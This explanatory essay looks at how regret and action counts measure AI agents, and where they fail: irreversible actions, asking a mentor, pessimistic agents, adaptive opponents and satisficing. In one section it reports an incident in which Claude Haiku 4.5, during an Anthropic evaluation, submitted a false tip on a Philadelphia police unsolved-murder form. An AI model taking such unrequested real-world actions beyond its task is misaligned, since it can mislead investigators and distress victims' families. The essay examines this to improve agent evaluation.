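Desktop software is closer to the work that people give to agents. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. OSWorld-Human (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) compared 16 agents with a sequence of steps worked out by hand for each task. Even the agents with the highest success rates took at least 1.4 times as many steps as necessary. The extra steps were also slow, because a step late in a task could take three times as long as one at the start.

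This standard is stricter than ARC Prize's, since the reference steps come from people who had already worked out how to do the task. An agent that takes 14 steps where 10 are enough might still take fewer than someone opening the program for the first time. Agents in OSWorld are also given their goal, and their models were trained on a great deal of text about spreadsheets and browsers, so wasted steps there are not mainly a sign of poor exploration. The agents in the study predate the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

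## When is low regret or a low action count the wrong aim?

An agent often can't undo its actions on a real website, unlike in a puzzle game. Most regret bounds assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If some mistakes are permanent, no algorithm can keep its regret low in every environment. An agent that saves actions by skipping a check may then do more harm than a slower one.

### Two doors

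Suppose an agent faces two identical doors. One leads to a reward of 1 on every step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can never come back after opening either. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

In a run of T steps, the best policy earns T. An agent that opens a door on the first step earns T if it picks the right door and 0 if it picks the wrong one. It has no information about which door is right, so its expected regret averages T/2 over the two possible arrangements, however it chooses. Waiting earns nothing, so an agent that delays does even worse. Every agent therefore has an expected regret of at least T/2 in at least one of the two arrangements. This bound grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm achieves sublinear regret in both.

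The agent learns quickly here. A single interaction reveals which door was the good one, but by then the answer is useless.

Standard regret bounds rely on assumptions that rule out this problem. If the environment returned the agent to the doors every H steps, a wrong choice would add at most H to regret, and only once. UCRL2's bound requires a path back, which would limit the loss to about the length of that path. RAFA's definition of regret compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so regret stops growing once the agent is behind the wrong door. Plaut and colleagues object that this definition counts such an agent as a success.

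An LLM agent can usually tell something about an action before taking it, for example from a button labelled "Delete account". If labels let it choose the right door 99% of the time, its expected regret is T/100, which is much lower than T/2 but still linear in T, because the agent gets no second attempt in which to use what it learned.

### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. At the doors, one query is enough if the mentor knows the way. Staying safe through a long run without asking all the time is harder.

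In their model, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of surviving is the product of these probabilities. They define

regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe)

A low average risk isn't enough, because an agent with a 0.1% risk per step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach 0 as runs get longer. This is possible because the algorithm is given the length of the run in advance and can be more cautious in longer runs.

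In general, though, a mentor helps only if the agent keeps asking. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 short sections, and knowing which of two actions is right in one section doesn't help predict which is right in another. Each wrong action adds an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections, and half of its guesses there will be wrong. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose share of queries shrinks to zero is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run.

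The result is much better if the mentor follows the kind of policy that an agent could learn in a problem without catastrophes. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have and uses these weights to propose an action. It then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to update the weights. Learning makes wrong proposals rare, and the similarity rule limits the harm each one can do. Both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks then approach 0.

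The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment that never resets. Regret now means the reward lost compared with a mentor who starts from the same place, so choosing the wrong door counts in full. Regret and the number of queries both grow at most at a rate of about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension and a million steps, this comes to about 32,000 queries, ignoring constants. With ten dimensions, it is about 530,000, more than half of all steps, and the share doesn't fall to 10% until the run reaches 10²² steps.

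Both guarantees assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues call that measurement a major open problem and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. An LLM agent would have to judge, for example, whether an unfamiliar web form resembles one its mentor has dealt with. The agent's performance also depends on the mentor's, and an agent that copies its mentor has no regret even if the mentor opens the wrong door.

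### Pessimism and safety limits

An optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 would open one of the doors at once, because either might lead to a reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020) take the opposite approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent has a prior over possible worlds. At each step, it selects the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

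At the doors, each arrangement has a probability of 50%, so the agent considers both, and the worst result behind either door is 0. When no policy guarantees more than 0, the agent lets a mentor choose. It also sometimes does so when the mentor would earn much more in a world drawn from the agent's beliefs.

This protects against disasters that nobody has thought of. For an event that has never happened before, the probability that the agent ever causes it without the mentor is at most

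(1 − β) / w

Here w is the prior probability of a copy of the real world that differs only in that the event permanently ends all reward. Until the event happens, the copy's predictions match the real world's, so experience provides no evidence against the copy. As long as the agent takes this copy into account, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. If w is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999.

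The proof assumes that the agent's prior includes the real world and enough such copies. It also applies to good events as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic agent avoids novelty in general. The agent can still outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent learns to favour the action worth 1.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They don't bound how often it asks in a run of a given length, and the calculation is infeasible unless the set of possible worlds is very simple.

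*Constrained exploration* needs no mentor. It adds one or more safety costs to the environment and limits each one. According to Plaut and colleagues, algorithms published by Liu et al. in 2021 and Stradi et al. in 2024 provably satisfy limits that the agent doesn't know at first. But the agent must start with a policy that keeps the safety costs below their limits by some margin, it must observe those costs, and the environment must reset periodically.

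The gap between the cost limit and the known policy's expected cost leaves room for exploration. Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 0.05 per episode, the known policy's expected cost is 0.02, and no policy's cost exceeds 1. The agent can then try a completely unknown policy in 3% of episodes, because the agent's overall expected cost per episode is at most 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.0494. However, a limit on expected cost still allows an occasional disaster, and the assumption of resets excludes the two-door example.

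### When one action outweighs a hundred

An action count gives every action the same weight. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about one of the killings, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

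In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action and judges that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. A false tip that reached detectives could still have wasted hours of their time and given a grieving family false hope. An action count treats submitting the form as one interaction, the same as opening the page. If the made-up task was to fill in the form, submitting it also counts as success.

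The model also got no timely feedback about the harm. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, so a police complaint could not have corrected the model during the run.

Regret can account for some actions being worse than others if someone assigns them different penalties. Suppose one agent finishes a task in 30 harmless actions. Another needs only 12, but one of these has a 5% chance of causing harm as bad as 1,000 wasted actions. If each action carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalties are 30 for the slower agent and 12 + 50 = 62 for the faster one, about twice as high.

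The same arithmetic shows when an extra check is worthwhile. If a check would catch 80% of the harmful cases, it saves the second agent the equivalent of 0.8 × 50 = 40 actions on average, so it is worthwhile even if it takes 39. If the risk were 0.01% instead of 5%, the check would save the equivalent of only 0.08 actions, so the agent should skip it. The agent needs a reasonable estimate of the risk to tell these cases apart, as in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. If no estimate is available, the agent can use a cruder rule and ask whenever a situation looks unfamiliar.

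Some extra actions, such as saving a copy of a file before editing it, make mistakes recoverable. A benchmark that rewards short runs discourages them. Under ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule, an agent that adds two precautionary actions to a task with a ten-action baseline lowers its score from 100% to 69%. The rule does no harm in a game, where there is nothing to protect, but it would be a bad rule for an agent that handles somebody's files.

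### Environments that react to the agent

Park, Liu and colleagues compared an agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. This comparison holds the environment's moves fixed, which makes little sense if the environment was responding to the agent.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the problem. In each round, the agent and its opponent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move.

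An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the next 99, a total of 104. The opponent cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Against those same moves, constant cooperation would have earned 3, so the agent's regret is 0. But if the agent had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have kept cooperating, and the agent would have earned 300.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced *policy regret* for such cases:

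policy regret = (reward of the best fixed action, if the agent had played it throughout and the environment had reacted to it) − (agent's actual reward)

| Agent | Reward over 100 rounds | Regret with the opponent's moves held fixed | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The two measures rank the agents in opposite orders. Ordinary regret penalizes the cooperative agent for not taking 5 in every round, even though the opponent would never have allowed that.

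Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the opponent's memory is unlimited. If the opponent never forgives a wrong first move, for example, the agent faces the same problem as with the two doors. If the memory is limited, their method converts any bandit algorithm with sublinear regret into one with sublinear policy regret. The method, described in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), groups rounds into blocks longer than the opponent's memory. In the example, the agent could repeat each move for ten rounds. A block of defection then earns at most 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 and a block of cooperation at least 0 + 9 × 3 = 27, so an ordinary algorithm that compares blocks will learn to cooperate.

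This problem arises when researchers treat a reacting environment as a bandit. For example, an LLM agent that sends a user daily reminders might have low regret on each day's choice, given how tired of reminders the user already is, and still do far worse than an agent that sent fewer from the beginning. The problem doesn't arise in an MDP whose state includes whatever the opponent remembers, because the best policy then accounts for the opponent's reactions.

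### Settling for good enough

Even when every mistake is recoverable, an agent may lose more reward finding the best action than it gains by using it. Suppose there are 1,000 arms, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that tries every arm once finds the best, but collects about 499 less reward during the search than if it had pulled the best arm every time. Another agent stops at the first arm with a reward of at least 0.95. It needs 20 pulls on average, loses about 10 during the search, and then loses about 0.024 on every later pull.

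After 1,000 pulls, the second agent has lost about 34. It stays ahead of the exhaustive searcher until about 20,000 pulls. But its regret grows linearly, so it fails the usual long-run standard, which the exhaustive searcher meets.

This strategy is called *satisficing*. The threshold of 0.95 was arbitrary. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) let the agent work out its own target as its beliefs change. The target is an action to identify instead of the best one, and it should be nearly as good but require less information about the environment. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) explains that a fixed rule of "anything within ε of the best" may miss an equally good target that is simpler to learn.

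*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the bound that Arumugam and Van Roy proved for their version of Thompson sampling:

Bayesian regret after T steps ≤ √(2 · A · R(D) · T) + 2T√D

A is the number of actions and D is the tolerance, the largest expected squared shortfall that the agent accepts. R(D) is the least information needed to identify a target within that tolerance. With D = 0, the target is the best action, and the bound matches Russo and Van Roy's 2016 bound up to a constant. A larger D reduces the first term because there is less to learn, but it adds a loss on every step. For example, accepting a typical shortfall of 0.05 gives D = 0.0025 and adds a loss of at most 0.1 per step. That can be worthwhile in a run of a few hundred steps, but not in one of a million.

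### The case for keeping regret

None of these problems requires abandoning regret as a measure. Most remedies change the standard the agent is compared with, then bound the resulting regret. The new standard may be a mentor, a fixed action judged after the environment has reacted to it, or a target that is good enough. Designers can account for unequal harms in the reward. The two-door result is also useful to them, because it shows that an agent whose mistakes could be permanent needs a mentor, prior knowledge or a way to reverse them.

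Regret also penalizes doing nothing, which a measure of safety alone wouldn't. An agent that avoids filing a false tip by never submitting a form also can't book a flight. A regret bound can also show how fast performance improves, whereas Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers only the distant future, and they say they would prefer finite bounds. The standard assumptions are reasonable for games, simulators and sandboxed code, where the operator can restore the earlier state.

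The weakness is that everything has to be measured on one scale. Someone has to decide in advance how many wasted actions a false police tip equals, and a harm that nobody anticipated gets no weight. Plaut and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with queries to the mentor. They report queries and regret separately because it isn't clear how to weigh one against the other. Evaluators of LLM agents could likewise report irreversible actions separately from the action count.
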